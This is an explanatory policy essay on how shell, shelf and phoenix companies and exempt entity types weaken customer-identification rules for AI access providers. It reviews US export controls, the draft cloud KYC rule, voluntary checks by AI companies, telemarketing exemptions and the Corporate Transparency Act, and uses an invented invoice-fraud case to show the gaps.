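# Shell Companies, Exempt Entities and Accountability for AI Misuse

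## How a company can stand between a person and responsibility

Accountability for AI misuse means that people answer for the harm they do with artificial intelligence by paying damages or fines, losing access to the technology or facing prosecution. None of this can happen until someone identifies the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use under its own authority, as distinct from the one that built it. Access providers are the businesses best placed to do this. They let others use an AI model, or the computing power to run one, directly or through the cloud. A deployer-identification rule is a legal duty or company policy requiring access providers to identify their customers before or while serving them.

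Rules of this kind have a weakness much older than AI. The customer may be a company, which costs little to create or abandon. People who expect trouble can act through a type of organisation the rule exempts, or through a company that no longer exists by the time anyone tries to sue it.

### Why the law separates a company from its owners

A legal entity is an organisation that can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 2000) gives it two attributes: managers with authority to commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets that its creditors can claim if it fails to perform. A human being has both too, but a company's assets are separate from its owners' wealth. A shareholder's personal creditors cannot break up the company to collect their debts, a protection that *Law and the Rise of the Firm* calls entity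 shielding. The company's creditors also cannot take the shareholder's house, because limited liability means that owners can lose only what they put into the company.

The House of Lords settled how far English law separates a company from its shareholders in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1896). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his solvent business to a company whose only shareholders were himself, his wife and five of their children. He held 20,001 shares and they held one each. He took part of the payment as £10,000 of debentures, secured loans to the company that rank ahead of its ordinary debts. After a series of strikes the company failed, owing its unsecured creditors £7,733. What little remained after an outside lender was repaid went to Salomon as debenture holder. The lower courts thought the company a sham and ordered him to cover its debts, but the Lords reversed them.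 Lord Halsbury found nothing in the statute that required a shareholder to be independent, and held that the founders' motives were "absolutely irrelevant" to the company's rights and liabilities.

The UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013) took this result as the starting point, although it looks harsh on the creditors. Lord Sumption observed there that most advanced legal systems recognise corporate personality, with some limits. The economic case for limited liability is strong. An investor can buy shares without checking how rich the other shareholders are, and shares can change hands easily because their value does not depend on who holds them. Lenders know that they can claim only the company's assets, so they have reason to watch its managers and to charge for the risk. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that English firms were already writing limits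 on liability into their contracts before Parliament made the protection generally available in 1855, which suggests that creditors would accept it if they were paid for the risk.

People injured by a company never negotiated a price for bearing that risk. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore call limited liability towards the victims of torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or deceit) a doctrine "of very dubious efficiency". Because victims do not choose what kind of entity harms them, the rule encourages owners to choose one that leaves the cost with someone else. Victims of AI-enabled fraud are in this position. The access provider has less reason than a lender to check a customer's finances. If it takes payment by card or in advance, it extends no significant credit, and its revenue does not depend on whether the customer could pay a judgment. An identification rule requires it to make inquiries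 that a bank would have made for its own protection.

Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and the person who controls it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they seldom do. In the divorce case *Prest*, the wife sought seven properties owned by companies that her husband, an oil trader, controlled. Under Lord Sumption's test, as quoted in the New Law Journal, a court may pierce the veil only when a person is already under a legal obligation or restriction and evades or frustrates it "by interposing a company under his control". The husband had not done that, and his wife obtained the properties on the separate ground that the companies held them on trust for him. IndiaCorpLaw's commentary on the case, *Petrodel v Prest* (2013), distinguishes this evasion from concealment, where a company merely hides the real actor. In a case of concealment, a court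 may look behind the company and identify that actor without piercing the veil.

In cases of AI misuse, it matters when the company was formed. A fraudster who forms a company to get round an existing court order fits Lord Sumption's test fairly well, but one who forms it before anyone has a claim fits it badly. Even if a court does not pierce the veil, the fraudster may still be liable. The UK Supreme Court noted that a controller can be personally liable, alongside the company, for what they did as its agent or as a joint actor. The company is therefore a poor legal defence to deliberate fraud, but it still helps the fraudster in practice, because someone has to find the controller and prove their part in the fraud while there is still money to recover.

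### Companies made for hiding

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes companies as "addressable" because their registration, designated agent and headquarters give other people somewhere to direct a claim. A shell company is registered and has an address, but it has little or no business, staff or assets of its own. Many shells have ordinary, lawful uses, such as holding a building or a patent. They were also the main means of hiding ownership in the 106 cases studied in *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. Front companies, which run a real business as cover, appeared less often.

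A shelf company is one that somebody registers in advance, leaves unused and sells to a buyer who wants a company that looks established. It is the obvious way around any check that treats a recent registration date as a warning sign. A company's age proves little even when it was not bought this way. The main company in *Prest* dated from 1993, lay dormant until 1996, and for the next six years apparently did nothing except hold houses and pass money to other companies in the group.

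A phoenix company is a new company that people use to carry on the business of their earlier company after it was closed, fined or banned. Its own papers can look normal because only its link to the earlier company makes it a phoenix, so a provider that examines each customer separately will see an ordinary start-up.

All of these have a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register. The registered owner or director may be a nominee, someone who lends their name on another person's behalf. FATF and Egmont Group found nominees in a large majority of their cases, often informal ones such as spouses, children or business associates, and warned that nominees can help people get round court orders that ban them from being directors. In the *Prest* companies, for example, most of the directors were the husband's relatives, and one director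 of the main company seems to have been the couple's cleaner on the Caribbean island of Nevis. The husband said that the company at the top of the group belonged to its own subsidiary. The trial judge accepted what the wife and a former colleague said about who was really in charge, but an access provider will never have that kind of evidence when it opens an account.

Rules that define ownership by percentage can miss an owner who splits his shares among nominees. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) gives the example of a man who holds half of a company through five nominees with 10 per cent each. If the rule covers only owners of 25 per cent or more, none of the five appears, and neither does he unless somebody asks whom they hold the shares for.

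### Four questions for a liability regime

A regime that means to hold deployers responsible has to answer four questions, and it meets them in this order:

1. Coverage: does the rule apply to this organisation?
2. Ownership: which human being is behind it?
3. Attribution: can anyone tie the harmful act to the account, from the account to the organisation, and from there to that human being?
4. Payment: does whoever is liable have enough reachable assets to pay?

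A regime with a more modest aim needs fewer steps. A provider can cut off a customer once it has tied the misuse to an account, but compensating a victim or punishing the person responsible requires all four steps.

In an invented case, Dunn, a fraud operator, plans to send small businesses false invoices that appear to come from their regular suppliers, and to follow up with phone calls in a cloned voice. Dunn has an agent register a company, Larkmoor Services Ltd, and pays an acquaintance a small fee to be its only director and shareholder. A week later Larkmoor opens an account with an access provider, describes its business as "customer support" and pays with a prepaid card. The provider's model writes the invoices and voices the calls. Victims pay into Larkmoor's bank account, and Dunn moves the money out the same day. When complaints begin, Dunn abandons Larkmoor and opens a new account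 in the name of a second company, which the agent registered at the same time as the first.

Entity shopping means choosing the legal form, size, place or ownership of an organisation so that a rule does not apply to it or cannot reach its owners. If the rule requires checks only on foreign customers, Dunn registers Larkmoor at home. If the rule applies only once spending reaches a certain level, Dunn divides the spending between companies. This works unless the rule adds together the spending of affiliates, which are companies that control one another or share a controlling owner. Using the acquaintance's name hides Dunn's ownership. Public authorities have not been good at identifying the owners behind such names. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) reports that only 9 per cent of countries met FATF's test of effectiveness in preventing the misuse of companies.

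How much someone can gain by choosing which entity operates an AI system depends on how the law is drafted. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Switching companies doesn't help anyone qualify for that exemption, because it depends on how the system is used. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also defines categories of organisation, including small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps". Wherever a duty is lighter for one category, people have a reason to set up a company that fits it.

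Short-lived companies obstruct the later stages of accountability, which are attribution and payment. Both take time, and Larkmoor exists for only a few weeks. The provider's records may connect the false invoices to Larkmoor's account, but linking Larkmoor to Dunn depends on bank records and an acquaintance who may know very little. The second company then signs up as a new customer with a clean history, so a pattern of misuse that would be obvious in one account is spread across several. Larkmoor is also judgment-proof, meaning it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages or fines it may owe, so these penalties do not deter misuse.

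Maritime law has long had a remedy for cases where a ship's owners are out of reach. As Leibo and colleagues recount, a claimant can proceed against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it if the owners, who may be abroad or behind shell companies, do not appear. A deployer that rents its model and computing power leaves no comparable asset for a court to seize.

### Where an identity check can sit

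Access to a model often passes through several hands:

model developer → cloud provider → reseller → deployer → end user

The developer trains the model. A cloud provider runs it on its own computers and sells access to it alongside other services. A reseller buys access and sells it on, perhaps inside its own product. The deployer puts the system to use, and the end user is whoever deals with the result, such as a member of the public typing into a company's chatbot. Real chains are often shorter. If a developer sells directly to Larkmoor, it is the only access provider involved.

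*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) divides the AI Act's version of the chain into model providers, system providers and deployers. It notes that model providers usually have more technical expertise, while those downstream better understand how people use the system. Knowledge of identity is also uneven, because each business knows its own customer and has to rely on that customer for information about anyone further down. If Dunn buys from a reseller, the developer sees only the reseller's account, with Larkmoor's requests mixed in with everyone else's.

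The business that opens a customer's account can check the customer's identity, whether it is the developer (for direct sales), the cloud provider or a reseller. Each is a potential gatekeeper, because wrongdoers need its service and it can refuse them. The reseller is closest to the deployer but may have the least money and the least reason to check carefully, so a drafter who starts with the developer or the cloud provider must also decide whether resellers have to pass their customers' identities up to them. Checks are harder for models that anyone can download. The developer then has no customer to identify, so only a business that rents out computing power can check, and somebody who runs the model on their own machines faces no check.

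These checks identify customers, and a customer need not be the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", with an exception for personal non-professional activity. The definition does not mention payment. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) examines the six roles that the Act groups together as "operators", and "customer" is not one of them. A reseller pays and may never use the system itself, while a parent company may pay for a subsidiary that does. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday can be a paying customer without being a deployer under the Act. If a thief uses an account with a stolen password, the registered customer is also a victim.

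In the invented case, Larkmoor is the provider's customer and, on paper, the deployer. There is a good argument that Dunn is a deployer too, because the Act's definition includes natural persons, running a fraud for profit is hardly a personal non-professional activity, and the system ran in substance under Dunn's authority. But the provider's file names a week-old company and an acquaintance who took a fee, and those names satisfy a rule that requires only the customer's name.

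## What AI providers must now find out about their customers

In the United States, a provider serving Larkmoor would not have to collect even those two names. As of December 2026, no federal rule in force requires companies that sell access to AI models to identify their customers. Existing identification duties apply to computing power, meaning the advanced chips that train and run models and the data centres that rent those chips out. These duties grew out of cybersecurity and export control, and the officials behind them were mainly concerned about foreign states. Nearly all companies that check who uses their models do so voluntarily.

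### A banking rule for cloud companies

Banks have long had to identify their account holders under "know your customer" (KYC) rules. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, applied the idea to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. It called for providers to verify the identity of people obtaining accounts and to keep records of the transactions. According to the order, foreign hackers rented American servers, and by the time investigators obtained the records through legal process, the hackers had moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence. This closely resembles the way a phoenix company operates. Foreign resellers made the hackers even harder to trace. In September 2021 the Department of Commerce (2021) asked for comments on how to carry out the order.

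*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes adapting this cybersecurity measure to AI. The scheme would address a gap in export controls, which could stop a Chinese company from buying an advanced chip but not from renting one. The US government would require companies that rent out computing power to identify customers who use enough of it to develop a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers. A provider can limit or end a customer's use of a rented chip at any time, whereas a chip that has been sold and has left the country is hard to recall.

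Egan and Heim wanted the threshold to change as the technology advanced, so that the scheme would not affect ordinary cloud customers. They also wanted other countries to adopt matching rules. They accepted that the scheme would not address every risk from AI. It would not catch Dunn, for example, whose fraud needs a finished model and very little computing power.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

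Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published its draft rule on 29 January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the draft to the 2021 order and to parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI.

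Each provider would need a written identification programme. It would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. The provider could choose how to verify the customer's identity, from documents or by other means. If the customer were a company, the same duty would apply to its beneficial owners, whom the draft defines as individuals who have substantial control of the company or own at least 25 per cent of it.

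The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would require American providers to "require their foreign resellers to do the same" and to stop supplying any reseller that did not. American resellers counted as providers themselves. Violations would carry the civil and criminal penalties of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful breaches. A provider could seek an exemption by running an approved programme to deter abuse of its services, so the draft accepted monitoring customers' activity as a partial substitute for identifying them.

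The draft would have left Larkmoor out for two reasons. It covered only accounts in which foreign persons have an interest, and Larkmoor's papers would show no such interest. It also covered only services on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". A customer who sends requests to a model that the provider hosts is using the provider's software, so an ordinary account with a model developer probably falls outside the definition even when the customer is abroad.

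Commenters on the draft disagreed more about whether it would work than about its aim. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a think tank that favours technological innovation, endorsed the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services but predicted that the proposed measures would not work. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called customer identification an important step "despite its limitations". They objected more to a separate requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and advised BIS to delay it until allies adopted similar rules.

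Comments on the draft rule closed on 29 April 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024). Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule, so the draft binds nobody. President Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports. The customer-identification part rests on his 2021 order, and Commerce could still finish it.

### Customer screening as the price of a chip licence

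The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did bring some identification conditions into force, as part of a relaxation of export controls. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. On 15 January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 going to users in China or Macau. To qualify, the exporter must certify a list of facts, several of them about people who will use the chips remotely.

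The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and pass it to BIS. It must also supply a list of intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent company headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It must confirm that nobody will give remote access to military or military-intelligence users, or to parties on certain restricted lists. Without the certification, or a commitment to submit it before export, BIS returns to a presumption of denial.

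Under these conditions, the exporter certifies what the buyer has told it, and the buyer relies on what its own customers have told it. The rule does not specify what documents the buyer must see, or require it to identify the human owner of a customer. The rule is much stricter about the hardware. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in any party to the sale must confirm the performance of every shipment, though it may test only a sample, whereas the customer screening needs no independent test. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts of the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", so it can decide how much to check.

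The bureau expects the forms themselves to take little time. Its paperwork estimate is for 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work, or about 17 minutes per application. That is enough time to list remote users, but not to find out whether the companies on the list are genuine.

One condition also covers models trained on the chips. A buyer that rents out computing power must not give the prohibited military users remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". Unless BIS agrees, it also must not transfer the weights of such a model, the learned numbers that make it work, to users not disclosed in the licence application. Read literally, this would stop the buyer from publishing the weights for anyone to download. Keeping military users off a public chatbot would also be hard without identifying its customers, but the rule sets no procedure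 for identifying them.

### Renting American chips in a third country

A Chinese company can avoid needing a licence for chips by renting them in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to such services, by what Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* calls an overwhelming majority.

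The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its existing powers to release its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose it without prior notice and comment. The rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, but its details may still change because comments are open until 19 January 2027.

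The rule controls the chips and does not regulate the rental contract. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, which includes China. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by selling through a reseller in Singapore if it knows that the reseller's customer is Chinese.

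A volume is significant when it exceeds 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold. A fraud operation needs far fewer, and leading laboratories use far more to train their models.

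The drafters anticipated some attempts to split business to stay below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule counts computing power across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance work as one. This makes it difficult to train one large model across supposedly separate sites. It is less of an obstacle to running many copies of a finished model, since each copy can work alone at its own site. The bureau's introduction calls recipients both "an entity" and "companies", so a drafter who borrows the threshold should settle whether several customers count together. If each counts alone, a group can spread its use among subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster advises its clients to consider commenting on how the rule aggregates computing power.

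Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A data centre operator therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask where a customer's parent company is. The rule also requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. But a well-prepared shell company is set up to keep the supplier from acquiring this knowledge, and a supplier that asks sensible questions, receives convincing false papers and sees no warning signs may well lack it.

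The duty continues after the chip is delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts selling more than the threshold amount to a Chinese group, it needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. Applying that exemption requires knowing what the customer is running as well as who it is.

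A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption makes an American parent company more valuable to chip buyers in those countries.

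The 2018 Act sets civil penalties for breaching export controls at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. Wilful violators face fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. BIS can also place a foreign company on its Entity List, which cuts it off from American suppliers unless they obtain a licence. Listing is probably a more serious threat than these penalties to a data centre that needs new chips every few years, but it matters much less to a company formed for a single contract.

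The rule does not clearly apply to data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays there is not exported, and "transfer (in-country)" in the regulations means a change of use or user within a foreign country. The 2024 draft would cover American cloud providers. While it remains a draft, a foreign customer may face closer questions from a data centre operator in Malaysia than from one in Virginia. Sanctions law still forbids American companies to deal with listed persons, but it does not prescribe an identity check for cloud customers.

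### Access to models

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the US government came to regulating AI models. It imposed export controls on the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains. The control did not apply to customers who only use a model through the developer's website, because they never receive the weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that this announcement was a rule that should have gone through congressional review, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The November 2026 rule ended the confusion by removing the control on weights.

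The EU's AI Act does not require model providers to verify their customers' identities either. China's provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, do require services that generate text, images, audio or video to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code.

Elsewhere the checks are company policy. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification for developers who want to use its more advanced models through its programming interface. Despite the name, its help page describes a check on a person acting for the organisation, who presents a government-issued identity document. Each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Larkmoor could pass, because Dunn's acquaintance has a genuine passport. The 90-day limit is still useful, because to verify the second company Dunn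 would have to wait or recruit a second acquaintance, who would be another possible witness.

Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for identification in 2026. According to its help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine platform integrity checks. They show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and an outside company, Persona, processes the result. Anthropic's terms separately exclude companies that are majority-owned from unsupported countries such as China. The ID check is good evidence that the person at the camera matches the document, but it doesn't establish whom that person works for or who owns that company.

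OpenAI and Anthropic both ask more of customers before giving them access to abilities that could do serious damage. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets individual security professionals verify their identity and businesses request access for a whole team. In 2025, it announced a biology programme that offers a less restricted model to institutions for work such as biodefence, after vetting that considers their safety controls and intended use. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. A newly formed company would have trouble showing a laboratory's safety record. But vetting an institution's work takes time, and providers cannot easily do it for every customer who wants help with routine tasks.

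### What each check would learn about an owner

Only the 2024 draft is meant to identify the people who own a corporate customer, and it is not in force. The two export rules cover the nationality of a corporate group. Finding a customer's "ultimate parent company" does not by itself identify the people who own that company, and if a person holds the customer's shares directly, or through a nominee in a third country, there may be no parent company for the supplier to find.

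| Rule or policy | Who checks whom | Evidence | Beneficial owner | Resellers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal, January 2024 (computing power; not in force) | American cloud providers check foreign customers | Identity, contact and payment details, which the provider verifies | Yes, from 25% ownership or substantial control | Foreign resellers must run the same checks | Civil and criminal penalties under emergency-powers law |
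| Chip licence conditions, January 2026 (computing power, with limits on models trained on the chips; in force) | Exporters certify how buyers in China and Macau screen remote users | Buyer's account of its KYC procedures; list of certain remote users | No; ultimate parent company | Yes, if the buyer rents out the chips | Presumed refusal of the licence; export-control penalties |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 (computing power; in force) | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres check customers for links to listed countries | "Robust due diligence"; no licence needed without "knowledge" | Partly; it looks for ownership or control from listed countries | Yes, through "indirect" access | Export-control penalties; loss of future chip supplies |
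| OpenAI's organisation verification (models; voluntary) | OpenAI checks a person acting for the organisation | Government identity document | No | Checks the account holder only | No access to the models concerned |
| Anthropic's identity checks (models; voluntary) | Anthropic checks selected users | Photo document, sometimes a selfie | No | Checks the account holder only | Loss of access |

None of the three American rules in the table covers a domestic fraudster who buys a small amount of access to a finished model, and nothing requires the two companies to keep their checks. They can drop a check that loses them customers, and someone rejected by one provider can try another that asks only for a payment card.

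## Deciding which organisations a rule covers

A legislature that wanted to close these gaps would first have to decide which access providers must check their customers, and which customers they must check. It could define each group by type of organisation, such as charities, banks or small firms, or by activity, such as making sales calls or renting out computing power.

A rule that covers organisations by status is easy to apply. A provider can look up a charity's registration in minutes, but may need weeks of usage records to learn what a customer does with a model. Customers can also lie about their plans, as Dunn did when describing Larkmoor's business as "customer support". But people can acquire a status, and a fraudster may find it easier to register a charity than to run an honest business.

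### Carriers, charities and political committees

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, has dealt with this problem for decades. The FTC Act exempts banks and common carriers (businesses, such as telephone companies, that must serve the public on equal terms), largely because other agencies regulate them. The Act also covers corporations only if they work for their own profit or their members' profit, which excludes most genuine nonprofits.

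In 2014 the FTC sued AT&T Mobility for slowing the connections of customers who had paid for unlimited data. AT&T answered that it was a common carrier for voice calls, and that this status exempted the rest of its business from the FTC's authority too. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 2016. On that reading, a large technology company could have escaped the FTC's authority by buying a small telephone company. The court reheard the case with more judges and held in 2018, under the same statutory wording, that the exemption covers only a company's services as a common carrier.

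Tax-exempt status alone does not determine whether a rule covers an organisation. The FTC's *Q&A For Telemarketers & Sellers About DNC Provisions in TSR* cites the agency's successful challenge to a supposed nonprofit that existed to find customers for other firms, which then charged those customers thousands of dollars in fees. The test is how the organisation actually operates, but the FTC had to go to court to apply it, and an access provider opening an account can check only the registration.

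Telemarketing law contains several versions of the charity exemption. The FTC issued its Telemarketing Sales Rule in 1995. According to the FTC's *Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024), the agency extended the rule in 2003 to calls asking for charitable donations, and in 2008 it prohibited prerecorded messages in both sales and charity calls. The agency has no jurisdiction over genuine charities, so these changes mainly affected the commercial call centres that charities hire. Charity calls remained exempt from the National Do Not Call Registry, the list of people who have asked telemarketers not to call them.

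The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, has its own do-not-call rules. According to a guide by the Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America (2025), the rules exempt calls "by or on behalf of" nonprofits, but not calls by their for-profit subsidiaries. The exemption therefore covers a commercial call centre when it calls on behalf of a nonprofit.

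Associated Community Services (ACS), a commercial fundraiser, worked for clients that claimed to support homeless veterans, children with autism and victims of house fires. Some of these clients spent as little as 0.1 per cent of their money on the cause. The FTC and 46 state and local agencies settled with ACS and related defendants in March 2021. According to the FTC, the operation made 1.3 billion calls to 67 million people and collected more than $110 million. It called more than 500 numbers at least 5,000 times each, and the fundraisers kept as much as 90 cents of every dollar.

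The FTC could use the rule's limits on prerecorded messages against the callers because they were commercial. It could not have done so if the rule had exempted everyone who calls on a charity's behalf. Even so, authorities had already brought 20 actions over ACS's fundraising. After ACS stopped operating in September 2019, one of its senior managers bought two related companies. The complaint alleged that the manager and a colleague used them to continue the same practices. The settlements required both companies to dissolve.

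Political fundraising has a wider exemption. The Telemarketing Sales Rule does not cover political solicitations at all, because they fall outside its definition of "telemarketing". Richard Zeitlin, who ran call centres from Las Vegas, raised money for political action committees (PACs), which collect money to influence elections. Some had names like Standing By Veterans. *The New York Times*, as quoted in Raw Story's *‘Liar your whole life’*, reported that he raised more than $145 million and kept at least 80 per cent of it, mostly legally.

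Prosecutors charged Zeitlin under the wire fraud law, which applies to anyone who lies for money by telephone, whatever kind of organisation they work for. ABC News' *Las Vegas man pleads guilty in lucrative telemarketing scam* describes donors who thought they were giving to charities when the money went to PACs or to Zeitlin's own companies. In December 2024 a judge sentenced him to 121 months in prison. The restitution and forfeiture recorded in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Richard Zeitlin* came to $8,906,760, about 6 per cent of what he had reportedly raised. General fraud law exempts no type of organisation, but prosecutors have to prove the lie, and by then most of the calls have already been made.

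### The Corporate Transparency Act

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act (CTA) on 1 January 2021 so that investigators could find out who owns American companies. The Act required most corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the entity or held at least 25 per cent of it. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the people who had handled their registration.

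The Act exempted 23 types of entity. Many were organisations whose owners some authority already knew or could easily find, including banks, insurers, listed companies and public utilities. The list also included tax-exempt organisations and large operating companies, defined as those with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in American sales and a physical office in the country. A law aimed at shell companies can sensibly excuse large firms and cover small ones, because a shell has no staff and few real sales.

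To qualify for the exemption for inactive companies, a company had to have existed since the start of 2020, hold no assets and have no foreign owner. It also had to have gone 12 months without changing hands. Without that last condition, the buyer of an old shelf company could have claimed the exemption on the day of purchase.

FinCEN's reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024. Existing companies had a year to file, companies formed during 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30. Larkmoor lasted only a few weeks, so it could have closed before even the 30-day deadline.

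Opponents of the Act sued before most companies' deadline. Two federal judges in Texas blocked the reporting rule nationwide, one in December 2024 and the other in January 2025. By 18 February 2025 both orders were on hold and FinCEN could enforce the rule again, so it set a new deadline of 21 March. But on 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies.

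On 26 March, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) formally exempted every company formed in the United States. The Treasury used a power in the Act to exempt further classes of entity. To use it, the Treasury Secretary must find that reports from the class would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing.

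FinCEN justified the exemption mainly by the cost of reporting. It had estimated that first reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in the first year, or less than $700 for each of about 32 million companies. It also estimated that a foreign company with a simple structure would need 90 minutes to file. FinCEN acknowledged that the exemption could create "illicit finance risks", but it expected banks to reduce them by continuing to ask corporate customers about their owners. It had not been able to measure how useful the lost information would have been to investigators.

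Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners, except any who are American. FinCEN justified treating them differently from American companies partly by citing FATF's finding that most of its shell company cases involved a corporation in a foreign jurisdiction. But FATF collected those cases from many countries, and an American shell company would presumably count as foreign in most of them.

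The exemption also depends on where a company was formed, not on who owns it. A corrupt foreign official who registers a Panamanian company to do business in Florida must report, but the same official can form a Florida company and report nothing. FinCEN itself mentions corrupt foreign officials and sanctions evaders when it describes the danger, yet they can easily avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States.

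On 11 August 2026 the Treasury announced a final rule making the exemption permanent (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule appeared in the Federal Register and took effect on 14 August, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026), which puts the number of companies covered at about 32 million under the original rule and 20,000 under the interim rule.

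FinCEN also plans to delete, all at once, the information that Americans and domestic companies have already reported, except anything filed after 10 February 2027. By FinCEN's own figures, companies had borne roughly $9 billion of the expected first-year costs by the end of 2024. A later government could restore the duty to report, but it would have to collect the information again.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to strike down the exemption and halt the deletion. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that the rule exempts 99.9 per cent of the businesses the Act covered. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that domestic companies remain exempt in the meantime but might have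 to report again if the states win. The Act itself remains in force, and Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to hear two challenges to it.

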